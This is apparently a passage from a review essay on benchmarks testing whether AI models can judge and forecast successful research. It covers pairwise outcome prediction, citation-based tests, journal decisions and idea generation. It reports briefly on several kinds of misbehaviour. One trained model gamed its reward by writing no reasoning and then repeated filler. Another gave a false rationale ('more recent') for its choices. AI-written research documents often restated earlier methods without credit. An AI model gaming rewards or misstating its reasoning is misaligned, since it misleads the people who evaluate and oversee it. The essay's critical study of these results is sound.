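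Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each, and the majority vote of each group of five was right on 48.9% of them. Using only the best expert's answers on each topic raised this to 60.0%, though Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their scores on these same pairs. The system was right on 64.4%.

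The experts may have had little idea which method would win, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. Individual experts agreed with the majority on 75.1% of pairs, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority 69% of the time.

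The system's lead over the experts is less certain. It got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22, a difference of about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. But the system's test was harder, because it had to be right in both orders, while the experts saw each pair once and could score 50% by guessing. Unmodified models have probably improved since then, as Claude Opus 5.5's result on TasteVal suggests.

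### Looking for superficial cues

A model could score well here without any intuition about research if winning ideas tend to be newer, longer or more complicated. Wen and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs by whether such a cue pointed to the winner. The system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and it slightly favored longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not notably reduce its accuracy.

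They also had a language model look for cues they might have missed. It compared small samples of ideas that the system had favoured and rejected, and proposed 500 differences between them, such as heavier use of probability theory. The researchers discarded differences that nearly always or hardly ever matched the winner, which left 289. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the difference pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. So the system seems to rely somewhat on such features, but not to depend on any one of them. Some of this reliance may be justified, because specialised methods may work better. However, the researchers tested one cue at a time, and a fine-tuned model could combine dozens of weak ones.

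The most convincing check used unpublished ideas. For an earlier study of idea generation, researchers had carried out 35 ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the standard method it was meant to improve on, and had 33 pairs left after removing ties. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often the new idea won, because always picking the baseline, for example, might have done better.

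### Training small models on leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs made from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked methods by benchmark score. Each pair is compared on one leaderboard, rather than by a majority over several benchmarks. The paper sorts the pairs by the gap between their two scores, measured in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores. After fine-tuning, most models did better on pairs with wider gaps.

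They fine-tuned two small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, and used the same two-order scoring rule. The table also gives results for the pairs that Wen and colleagues shared, and for 705 pairs from papers from 2024 onwards in other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry.

| Model | Main test | Newer pairs from other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
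| Llama 3.1, unmodified | 30.0% | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on winners | 56.5% | 31.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, unmodified | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3, trained on winners | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, unmodified, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

The summary of the paper gives 30% for untrained models and 77.1% after training, but these figures come from different models. Qwen3 rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, and Llama rose from 30.0% to 56.5%.

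Part of this improvement is unrelated to judging research. Unmodified Qwen3's 3.6% on the newer pairs is the score expected of a model that ignores the ideas and names the same position 96% of the time. If training taught such a model only to answer consistently, its score would rise to about 50%. The main test results clearly show that the trained Qwen3 learned more than that, but its 45.7% on the newer pairs from other fields isn't enough to distinguish real skill from consistent guessing.

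The main test is also easier than real forecasting, because Mule and colleagues split the ideas randomly within each period, not by date. A model judging two methods from 2019 may have learned from training pairs which kinds of method won in 2023. The 67.5% result on Wen and colleagues' pairs is better evidence that some of the skill transfers, since none of those ideas appeared in the training set.

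### Recognising a mechanism and predicting its arrival

Pairwise tests assume that both experiments will happen and produce a result. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also ask whether and when results will arrive. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight areas of science. Most are papers in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, or prominent AI papers and benchmark records.

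Each event can produce four kinds of question. For one event, a study of drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine, GPT-5.4 had to choose among four ways of strengthening pain relief without worsening side effects, predict whether a certain finding would appear by December 2025, name the month in which it would appear, and propose a method of its own. It chose the wrong approach. The finding appeared in December 2025, but GPT-5.4 had predicted that it would not appear by then and had dated it to November 2029.

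On average, models did far better at choosing the approach than at the other tasks. GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model exceeded 52.6% at predicting whether a result would arrive, while always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%. Models also seem to find it easier to recognise a promising approach in a list than to think of one. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own method, an AI judge gave it 5.0 out of 10 overall and only 3.3 for resemblance to the method that worked.

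However, the yes-or-no questions may be a poor test of foresight. They were written from published findings, some of which were altered to make the answer "no". GPT-5.4 rejected the morphine finding because so specific a result was unlikely to appear by a given date, which would be sensible reasoning for most such descriptions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticises similar questions in tests based on news stories. One example is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Models also scored near 50% on findings from before their training cutoffs (GPT-5.4 got about 50.3% right), so the low scores can't be due only to an inability to predict the future.

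Every model dated events too late on average, by a median of 4 months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, but the choice of events would produce the same pattern. If an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a sensible guess is five years. But if the test includes only advances that arrived within two years, the average true answer is one year, and the guess looks four years too late. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. It reached 83% in May, and every model had predicted a later date, though this is only one example.

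People predicted the outcomes of 100 AI-related events better than GPT-4o did when both had the same background material. They answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the correct approach 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. But GPT-4o was an old model by then, and the participants answered after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognised, though information they had absorbed without noticing may still have helped them.

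### When the model may already know the result

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two ways that information from the future can leak into a test. The model can read the information during the test, or it can have already learned it in training.

Reading material can leak later information even when searches are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute ranked near the top because the search engine's ranking reflected later events. Wen and colleagues used a similar date limit with a modern search engine, so papers that became important after June 2024 may have ranked higher than they would have at the time.

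Training cutoffs don't reliably prevent leakage through the parameters. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, and later material can still enter the training data, for example through data on users' preferences. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only strict limit. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, ten months after its stated cutoff, and many of the test papers probably appeared in between. Leakage matters less for the comparison between GPT-4.1 before and after fine-tuning, unless fine-tuning made the model better at using what it had memorized.

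A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it is to establish whether a model remembers a paper. Researchers hid the follow-up experiments in four AI safety papers and asked seven models to predict them. To check for memory, they also asked each model whether it recognised the censored papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes for one paper, while larger and newer models did not. The researchers excluded the results of the two models that answered yes for that paper. The two yes answers were almost certainly false. Another researcher pointed out that Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper came out.

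The experimenters accepted the objection and asked models to name a paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the disputed paper. For a different paper, three models named four of the five authors, but most of that group had written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, so this didn't prove that the models remembered the paper. Models also matched some authors by giving common surnames such as Li and Wang. The critic suggested asking for as many details of a paper as possible and comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have seen it.

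Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, show why this comparison is necessary. They gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. A model whose training text ended in 2011 ranked strong quarters from 2012 to 2024 above weak ones 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could not have known the answers, so beating chance does not prove that a model remembers them. Arunkumar and colleagues also examined a popular check that treats a text as familiar if the model gives even its least predictable words a fairly high probability. When they compared its results with an open model's training data, the check mostly sorted documents by period and type rather than by whether the model had seen them.

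### What published comparisons leave out

Even a model with no memory of the results would be tested on an unusual selection of research, because most failed ideas never reach a conference. The losing idea in one of Wen and colleagues' pairs is often an older method that was good enough to publish, so the test mostly compares one successful idea with another. A scientist deciding what to try next has to spot ideas that won't work at all.

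Authors may also put more effort into tuning their own method than into tuning the competing methods, in which case the label partly reflects that effort. Mule and colleagues' leaderboards reduce this problem because different teams often report the competing scores. But those teams may have used models of different sizes or different amounts of data, which is why Wen and colleagues refused to compare results across papers.

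The wording of the descriptions can also reveal the winner. A paper written after a success tends to explain the features that turned out to matter, and a summary can keep that emphasis even without the results. Mule and colleagues had another model paraphrase the winning ideas, and accuracy barely changed. The predictions therefore did not depend on particular phrases, but a paraphrase still explains the same features as the original. Descriptions written before the experiments would be a better test, and the 33 pairs of unpublished ideas are the closest these studies come to it.

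### Is this intuition?

Recognition in Herbert Simon's sense does not involve extended reasoning, but a model may use it to predict an experiment's result. Wen and colleagues' system even reads several papers before making a prediction.

Tests that forbid written reasoning come closer to Simon's sense of intuition. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy math competition problems immediately, with only a number. One problem asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. (The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and so on, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.) Claude Opus 4.5 got this right and solved 45% of the set. When it could reason in writing first, it solved 91%.

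Greenblatt had first tried better-known competition problems. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of those correctly without reasoning, and did as well on hard ones as on easy ones, which suggests that it was recalling answers. On the problems he used instead, it did worse on harder ones, as one would expect if it was mostly solving them.

But some immediate answers that look intuitive may come from hidden calculation. Opus 4.5's score rose to 51% when the prompt repeated the problem five times or added a meaningless count from 1 to 300. The extra text contained no new information, but it gave the model more room for internal computation before it had to answer. Greenblatt says his results neither establish nor rule out that the gain comes only from arithmetic.

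These tests measure intuition in different senses. Greenblatt's test measures how much a model can do without writing down its steps, on problems where writing them down would lead to a certain answer. Outcome prediction is closer to what scientists usually mean by intuition, which is a sense of what will work when reasoning can't settle the question.

The fine-tuned models come closest to combining the two. Wen and colleagues got 77.0% by training GPT-4.1 only on the winners, and about 48% by training it on its own written reasoning. Mule and colleagues' best result on their main test also came from a model that predicted the result without reasoning first. They then rewarded models for correct predictions made after some reasoning, but one soon stopped writing any reasoning. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before giving its prediction. Another model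 justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

These models had received rapid feedback from thousands of examples with known winners, which researchers seldom get. Reasoning still helps in some settings. It raised Fable 5's score on TASTE, the Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering did better on unfamiliar pairs, and GPT-5 gained about three points on Mule and colleagues' main test when it reasoned for longer.

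## Predicting which papers are cited and which ideas are pursued

An experiment can show which of two methods scored higher, but not whether either was worth trying. Some evaluators therefore judge an idea by how the research community later responded: whether others cited the paper, which journal accepted it, or whether anyone pursued the same idea. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark that takes this approach, gives models only material from before a cutoff date and scores their judgements against later citations, awards and shifts in researchers' agendas.

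Records like these have practical advantages over a panel of experts. Baig and colleagues needed ten researchers to produce 92 usable pairs for TASTE, whereas one collection of citation comparisons contains almost 700,000. Papers have dates, so an evaluator can limit a test to those that appeared after a model's release. The verdict would be hard to fake, because many researchers would have to cite or publish against their own judgement. The records also pool thousands of decisions, which helps if individual judges are unreliable. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, cite an analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers' agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

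### Ranking papers by the speed of their citations

*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) measures a paper's worth by its citation velocity, the number of citations it gains per month. The researchers started with 200 papers from early 2024, each with at least 20 citations, on reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. They kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by citation velocity over their first 15 months.

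A language model condensed each abstract into a paragraph that described the approach but left out the results. The model under test then compared these paragraphs in pairs and chose one from each pair. From its choices, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by their wins and losses. A model's score is the correlation between its ranking of the papers and their ranking by citation velocity.

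Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. It made little difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue or which would gain citations faster. Longer summaries, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it saw each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. If the quantities behind both rankings follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the faster-cited of two papers about 68% of the time.

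Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the models do not have superhuman taste. They do not claim that it is worse than people's, which is sensible because nobody gave people the same test. With only 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.32 to be distinguished from chance, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability.

### Why the SciJudge models scored higher

Three months later, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, reported much better results. They collected 2.1 million papers from an online archive, mostly in physics, computer science and mathematics, and formed 696,758 training pairs. Both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same date, but one has clearly more citations. They trained several open models, called SciJudge, to reason about the titles and abstracts of both papers in a pair and then name the more cited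 one. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On a test of 728 pairs, the SciJudge model built on Qwen3-30B scored 80.6%, and the largest SciJudge model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 83.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.7% without special training. As in Wen and colleagues' test, a model got credit for a pair only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Training cannot explain the contrast with TastyBench, since an ordinary Gemini model did well on the SciJudge test and a slightly older one did badly on TastyBench. The tests differ in several ways, including the size of the citation gap between papers. In each SciJudge pair, the more-cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. TastyBench ranks all 38 papers, including those with nearly equal citation rates, and its 20-citation minimum removed rarely cited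 papers.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model's ratings and the papers' citations (on a logarithmic scale) both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. If two papers' citations differ by d standard deviations, the model picks the more cited one with probability

Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With ρ at 0.5, the model is right about 67% of the time on randomly chosen pairs, but 79% of the time when the papers are two standard deviations apart.

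TastyBench also covers a narrower range of topics, since all its papers try to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning. A subfield in the SciJudge data can be as broad as machine learning, so a model can often succeed by knowing which topics are popular. In one pair, the 30-billion-parameter SciJudge model correctly chose a new training algorithm over a method for generating practice instructions. Its reasoning mentioned the topic's relevance and the paper's "citation momentum", and predicted that algorithms would stay useful for longer.

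An abstract usually reports how well the method worked, and authors write it to attract readers. TastyBench's paragraphs omit the results, so they are closer to what a scientist knows when choosing a project.

Memory may have helped some models on the main SciJudge test, because its papers date from 2024 or earlier, but it can't account for all of the trained models' success. In a revised version of their study, Tong and colleagues tested the models on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models they had trained. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on these pairs before training and 81.4% after. However, these papers had less than a year to collect citations, so the result shows only that the model can predict early attention.

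Some of the improvements are less impressive than they look. The smallest model's score rose from 7.0% to 72.1%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to answer consistently, as with Mule and colleagues' models. The lead over models without this training has also shrunk. On the revised study's new test of 1,000 pairs, SciJudge scored 82.7% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%, a difference of 11 pairs.

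### What citations reward

Citations depend on many things besides an idea's merit. A field with ten times as many papers offers roughly ten times as many chances to be cited. Researchers also tend to cite famous authors and fashionable topics, and early attention attracts more attention. Gong and colleagues add that citations build up over years, so they aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TastyBench* itself describes citations as a flawed proxy.

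Tong and colleagues matched papers by subfield and date, which removes much of the advantage of age and field size. Their revised study also includes two stricter sets of pairs. In one, both papers come from the same computer science professor, subfield and three-month period, so the professor's fame favors neither paper. In the other, the titles and abstracts are close in meaning, which limits the advantage of a popular topic. Neither set removes every advantage. For example, one of the professor's two papers may have a better-known co-author, or may have appeared in the week that a large company adopted a similar method.

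How well a model predicts citations also seems to depend partly on the field. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science pairs, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.8% in physics but fell from 70.5% to 63.9% in mathematics. Most of the other models improved in both.

Other evaluators have built prestige into the ground truth instead of trying to remove it. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) score papers on seven dimensions. Citations make up 29.5% of the total, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the number of authors and countries on the team 10.1%. They set these weights by measuring how well each dimension predicted citations and journal standing. In one example, a 1998 physics paper on cooling trapped atoms scored 46 out of 100 overall, with 79 for breaking with earlier work and 14 for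 its team. The same paper would have gained almost nine points with the largest and most international team in the collection, though it is hard to see why that should count as better taste.

### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues used journal decisions instead of citations. They took 120 management articles published after June 2025 and reduced each to a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. Models and people then sorted the pitches into four levels, from "exceptional" to "limited". The correct level depended on the standing of the journal that published the article, as judged by the team's management specialists. Each level contained 30 articles, so guessing would score 25%.

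Eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38.8%. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of pitches, excluding the 31 ties. Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other management pitches labelled with their journals' levels. The fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, and the small Qwen3-4B did best.

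The models' low scores before training partly reflect the four-level format. Six of the eleven models never used the lowest level, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single level. A model that calls nearly everything "strong" will score about 25% even if it can tell which pitches are better. Gong and colleagues also had models choose the better of two pitches, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after, while GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% without fine-tuning. So fine-tuning improved the model's judgement, but by much less than the four-level scores suggest. Much of what the model learned was probably where management journals set the cutoffs between levels. Similarly, the experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on which level each deserved.

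The same method worked in seven other social sciences, with the best model's accuracy ranging from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The psychology result is suspiciously high, because editors also consider the quality of an article's data and analysis, which the pitches leave out. The models may have learned which topics and theories each group of journals prefers. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would also have done well if such cues were enough. But untrained models haven't seen thousands of examples linking topics to levels, so their failure doesn't rule out this explanation.

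Journals' preferences also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles, and it assigned the top level about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues think standards had risen in the meantime. A model trained on past decisions would have to be retrained regularly, and could hold back a field if editors relied on it while researchers' interests were changing.

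*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that finance papers that a language model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading journals within two years, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from a base rate of 6.5%. The authors' universities, earlier publications and editorial experience did not predict publication in that sample, which suggests that journal decisions need not mainly reflect authors' fame. The useful information came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition. Because these are qualities of a finished paper, the result is little evidence of whether a model could have picked out the best projects at the start.

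### Comparing generated ideas with later papers

Evaluators can use citations and journals to judge papers that already exist. To test whether models can propose worthwhile ideas, they can give a model the literature up to a certain date, ask it for ideas, and check whether researchers later did similar work. The result depends heavily on what counts as similar.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, introduce IdeaForecastBench, which covers 52 topics in machine learning. For each topic, they set 12 monthly cutoffs, which gives 624 forecasting episodes. In each episode, a model sees material from earlier papers and writes five ideas. A program finds the ten papers from roughly the next three months that are closest in meaning to each idea, and an AI judge scores each paper from 0 to 3 on three questions: whether it addresses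 the same problem (P), whether it uses the same method (M), and how specifically it carries out the idea (S). A paper matches if

P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2

and each paper can count for only one idea.

In one example, a model proposed automating a search for jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, with a planner choosing the tactics. A later paper, whose system chose from seven known attacks, counted as a match. Another paper got the same scores for problem and method, but its system discovered its own tactics, so the judge gave it only 1 for specificity and it did not count as a match.

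With five ideas per episode, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of episodes when it worked from a summary of recent papers, and in 48.7% when it worked directly from recent abstracts. Having five attempts makes these rates less impressive. Only 29.7% of the individual ideas written from summaries matched, and if each idea had that chance independently, at least one of five would match 83% of the time.

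The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did even better, with a match in 94.9% of episodes. Li and colleagues suspected that its ideas were vaguer, so they had a model rate how general the ideas were without seeing later papers. On a scale from 0 to 12, Qwen2.5-7B's ideas averaged 6.58 and GPT-4.1's 3.58. Among all the rated ideas, 40.6% of the most general group matched a later paper, compared with 20.5% of the most specific group. Counting only matches with the top score for specificity reduced Qwen's lead only slightly, from 19.2 to 16.3 percentage points. But that score measures how closely a paper fits an idea, and many papers can closely fit a broad idea, so the researchers could not determine how much of the lead came from foresight.

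*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison. It gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, had each write sets of 300 proposals, and compared these with papers from January to August 2026. One measure compares reference lists. The similarity of two lists is the number of sources they share divided by the number of distinct sources across the two lists. If two papers each cite ten sources and share four, the similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. A program finds the most similar human paper for each proposal and the most similar proposal for each human paper. It averages the similarities in each direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is high only if both are high. A set of proposals that all cite the same small part of the literature therefore scores poorly.

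The other measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge then checks whether a 2026 paper agrees with any of the five proposals closest to it under each heading. Rarer agreement counts for more. If a share p of the human papers agree with another human paper under a heading, that heading has the weight

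w = −log₂ p

In machine learning systems, 42.6% of the 2026 papers shared a motivation with another paper but only 4.0% shared an approach, so a shared approach counts nearly four times as much as a shared motivation.

The models averaged about 26% of the human level on reference lists and 18% on ideas. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with each other. For ideas it is only 10.5% to 13.9%, because researchers seldom duplicate each other's work. Papers from the summer of 2026 could all respond to a discovery made that spring, but the models had no information from after the previous December. Some of the gap therefore reflects this missing information rather than poor taste.

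The models came closer to the human papers on problems than on solutions. One 2026 paper concerned language models that divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and lose time loading experts into fast memory. The paper's solution was to train the model to reuse recently loaded experts. One AI proposal identified the same problem, but its solution was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which experts it would need, so that a program could load them early. Another AI proposal matched the human approach. Zhong and colleagues had the models write up to seventeen times as many proposals, but this helped only a little.

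### The expected idea and the idea nobody had

A high matching score means that a model proposed what researchers were about to do anyway. Matching is useful for forecasting a field, but it is an odd standard for creativity. A group adds little by pursuing an idea that several others will publish within months. A brilliant idea that nobody else has gets no credit, even though it comes closest to Boden's historical creativity.

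Zhong and colleagues tested whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which was which. For expected success, the unmatched proposals scored 46.6 out of 100, the matched ones 54.2, and the human papers about 70. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas.

The evidence for this is mixed. Matched and unmatched proposals received nearly the same overall rating (39.2 and 37.9). Reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so a low opinion of AI work could have affected their scores. Matching was also a poor guide to which models had good ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest rating (22.5), while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest of the six models (46.9). Each model had only 16 proposals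 in the review, so the exact order is uncertain, but these results give no reason to think that training a model to match more papers would improve its ideas.

### Using the predictor as a reward

A model that predicts citations can also help train a model that writes ideas. Tong and colleagues gave a generator the title and abstract of a recent paper and had it write eight follow-up ideas, each as a new title and abstract. A small SciJudge model then compared all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, so an idea that beat five of the other seven received 5/7. Training made the generator more likely to write ideas like those that earned high rewards.

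Three leading models tested the result by voting on which of two ideas would gain more citations. The larger trained generator, with 30 billion parameters, beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers and on 83.0% of another 200 from later months. Training raised its win rate from 37.5% to 61.0% against GPT-5.2 and from 20.5% to 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of this improvement did not depend on learning from citations. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary model without citation training as the judge, the generator still beat its original version 73.0% of the time, 23 points above an even split. Citation training added another 8.5 points. The first 23 points may reflect a style that language models in general rate highly.

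The voting models are also a weak check on the training, because they received the same instructions as the judge that supplied the rewards. Tong and colleagues argue that the three models' majority vote is a reasonable measure because it picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of the SciJudge test pairs, but those pairs were abstracts of finished research. An abstract generated for work that nobody has done can include any result, and a judge that associates large improvements with citations may reward it for results that no one has obtained.

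Even an honest judge's ratings become less reliable when a generator is optimised against them. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the citations ideas would eventually receive. The best-rated of eight ideas will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average in its rating, but only about 0.7 standard deviations above average in expected citations. Repeated training can widen this gap because it favours the qualities the judge overrates as well as those that make an idea good.

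Li and colleagues also trained a generator, using a reward based on whether later papers realised its ideas. It had at least one match in 54.5% of episodes, slightly below the 57.1% for the same base model without this training, given recent abstracts. This result may reflect the software more than the training, because the program that passed the ideas to the judge cut the description of the approach to about four words. Nobody carried out the generated ideas in either study, so neither shows whether the rewards led to better research.

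## Writing research ideas and carrying them out

A research idea that looks good on paper may fail when someone tries it. A group at Stanford University examined this problem in two studies. In the first, experts reviewed written ideas from people and from an AI system without knowing which were which. In the second, researchers carried out some of the same ideas and other experts reviewed the results.

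### Rating ideas on paper

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, including 24 who did both. All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing the instructions given to a language model to get better results. Such projects need little computing power, so someone could carry them out later.

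The study tried to make the human and AI proposals differ only in their ideas. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy, and the AI system produced an idea on the same topic. Otherwise the model might have chosen safer topics than people do, and reviewers would have been scoring the topics. All the proposals followed the same template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in one style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. Blinding worked less well for Zhong and colleagues, whose reviewers recognised most of the AI proposals but also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work.

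The AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then compared the distinct ideas in pairs over five rounds, and the top-ranked ones entered the study. One of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand to form a third group.

The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
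|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The evidence for a lead in excitement was weaker, and the differences in feasibility could easily be due to chance. Even the lead in novelty was modest. If scores follow bell curves, a random review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 62% of the time.

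The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the AI system generated many ideas while each person contributed only one. The study therefore compared ideas selected from thousands of AI ideas with ordinary ideas that experts wrote up in about five and a half hours.

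Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also agreed little with each other. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement by the same measure was 71.9% for papers submitted to a conference, whose reviewers could see results.

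### Copied ideas that look new

A novelty score also depends on whether the reviewer knows the earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents, rather than to rate how novel the documents were. The experts found that 24% of the documents either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work, and the source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Including unconfirmed cases raises the rate to 36%. A further 32% of the documents partly overlapped with earlier work. With only 50 documents, the confirmed rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

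Ordinary reviewers miss such copying because they judge whether an idea seems new, usually assuming that the writer has credited any sources. To show that an idea is copied, they would have to find the particular paper it came from, which may use different terms for every part of the method. Reviewers in the Stanford study spent about 32 minutes on each idea, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new. But a reviewer who doesn't already know the source could easily fail to find it in half an hour.

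Software has a similar problem because many plagiarism checkers look for shared wording, and a language model can describe someone else's method in entirely new words. The copied documents got past the checks built into the AI research systems, and other automated detectors also proved inadequate in controlled experiments. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a set of shared challenges in text analysis, explains that as paraphrasing improves, matching passages matters less and finding the source becomes the crucial step. A single copied paragraph may condense several sources. Newer checkers search for sources. The survey describes one that retrieves related papers, ranks them by features such as purpose and mechanism, and compares an idea with the top ten. Its accuracy was about 81%, but it was tested on only 32 ideas.

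The experts read only AI documents, so nobody knows how often they would have found copying in human work. Gupta and Pruthi instead searched peer reviews of human papers for signs of plagiarism, but peer reviewers would miss copying there for the same reasons they miss it in AI documents. The developers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, replied that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions that human authors also make. Having experts check a mixed set of human and AI documents, with the authors hidden, would help to show whether AI systems copy more often than people. Even if people copy just as often, the 24% rate is a reason to distrust high novelty scores for AI ideas, because a restated method isn't new to the model or to the world.

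### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

In the second Stanford study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI system and 19 from people. Participants chose their preferred topics but received a random idea within them, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each participant handed in code and a short paper, and 58 experts wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas had come from.

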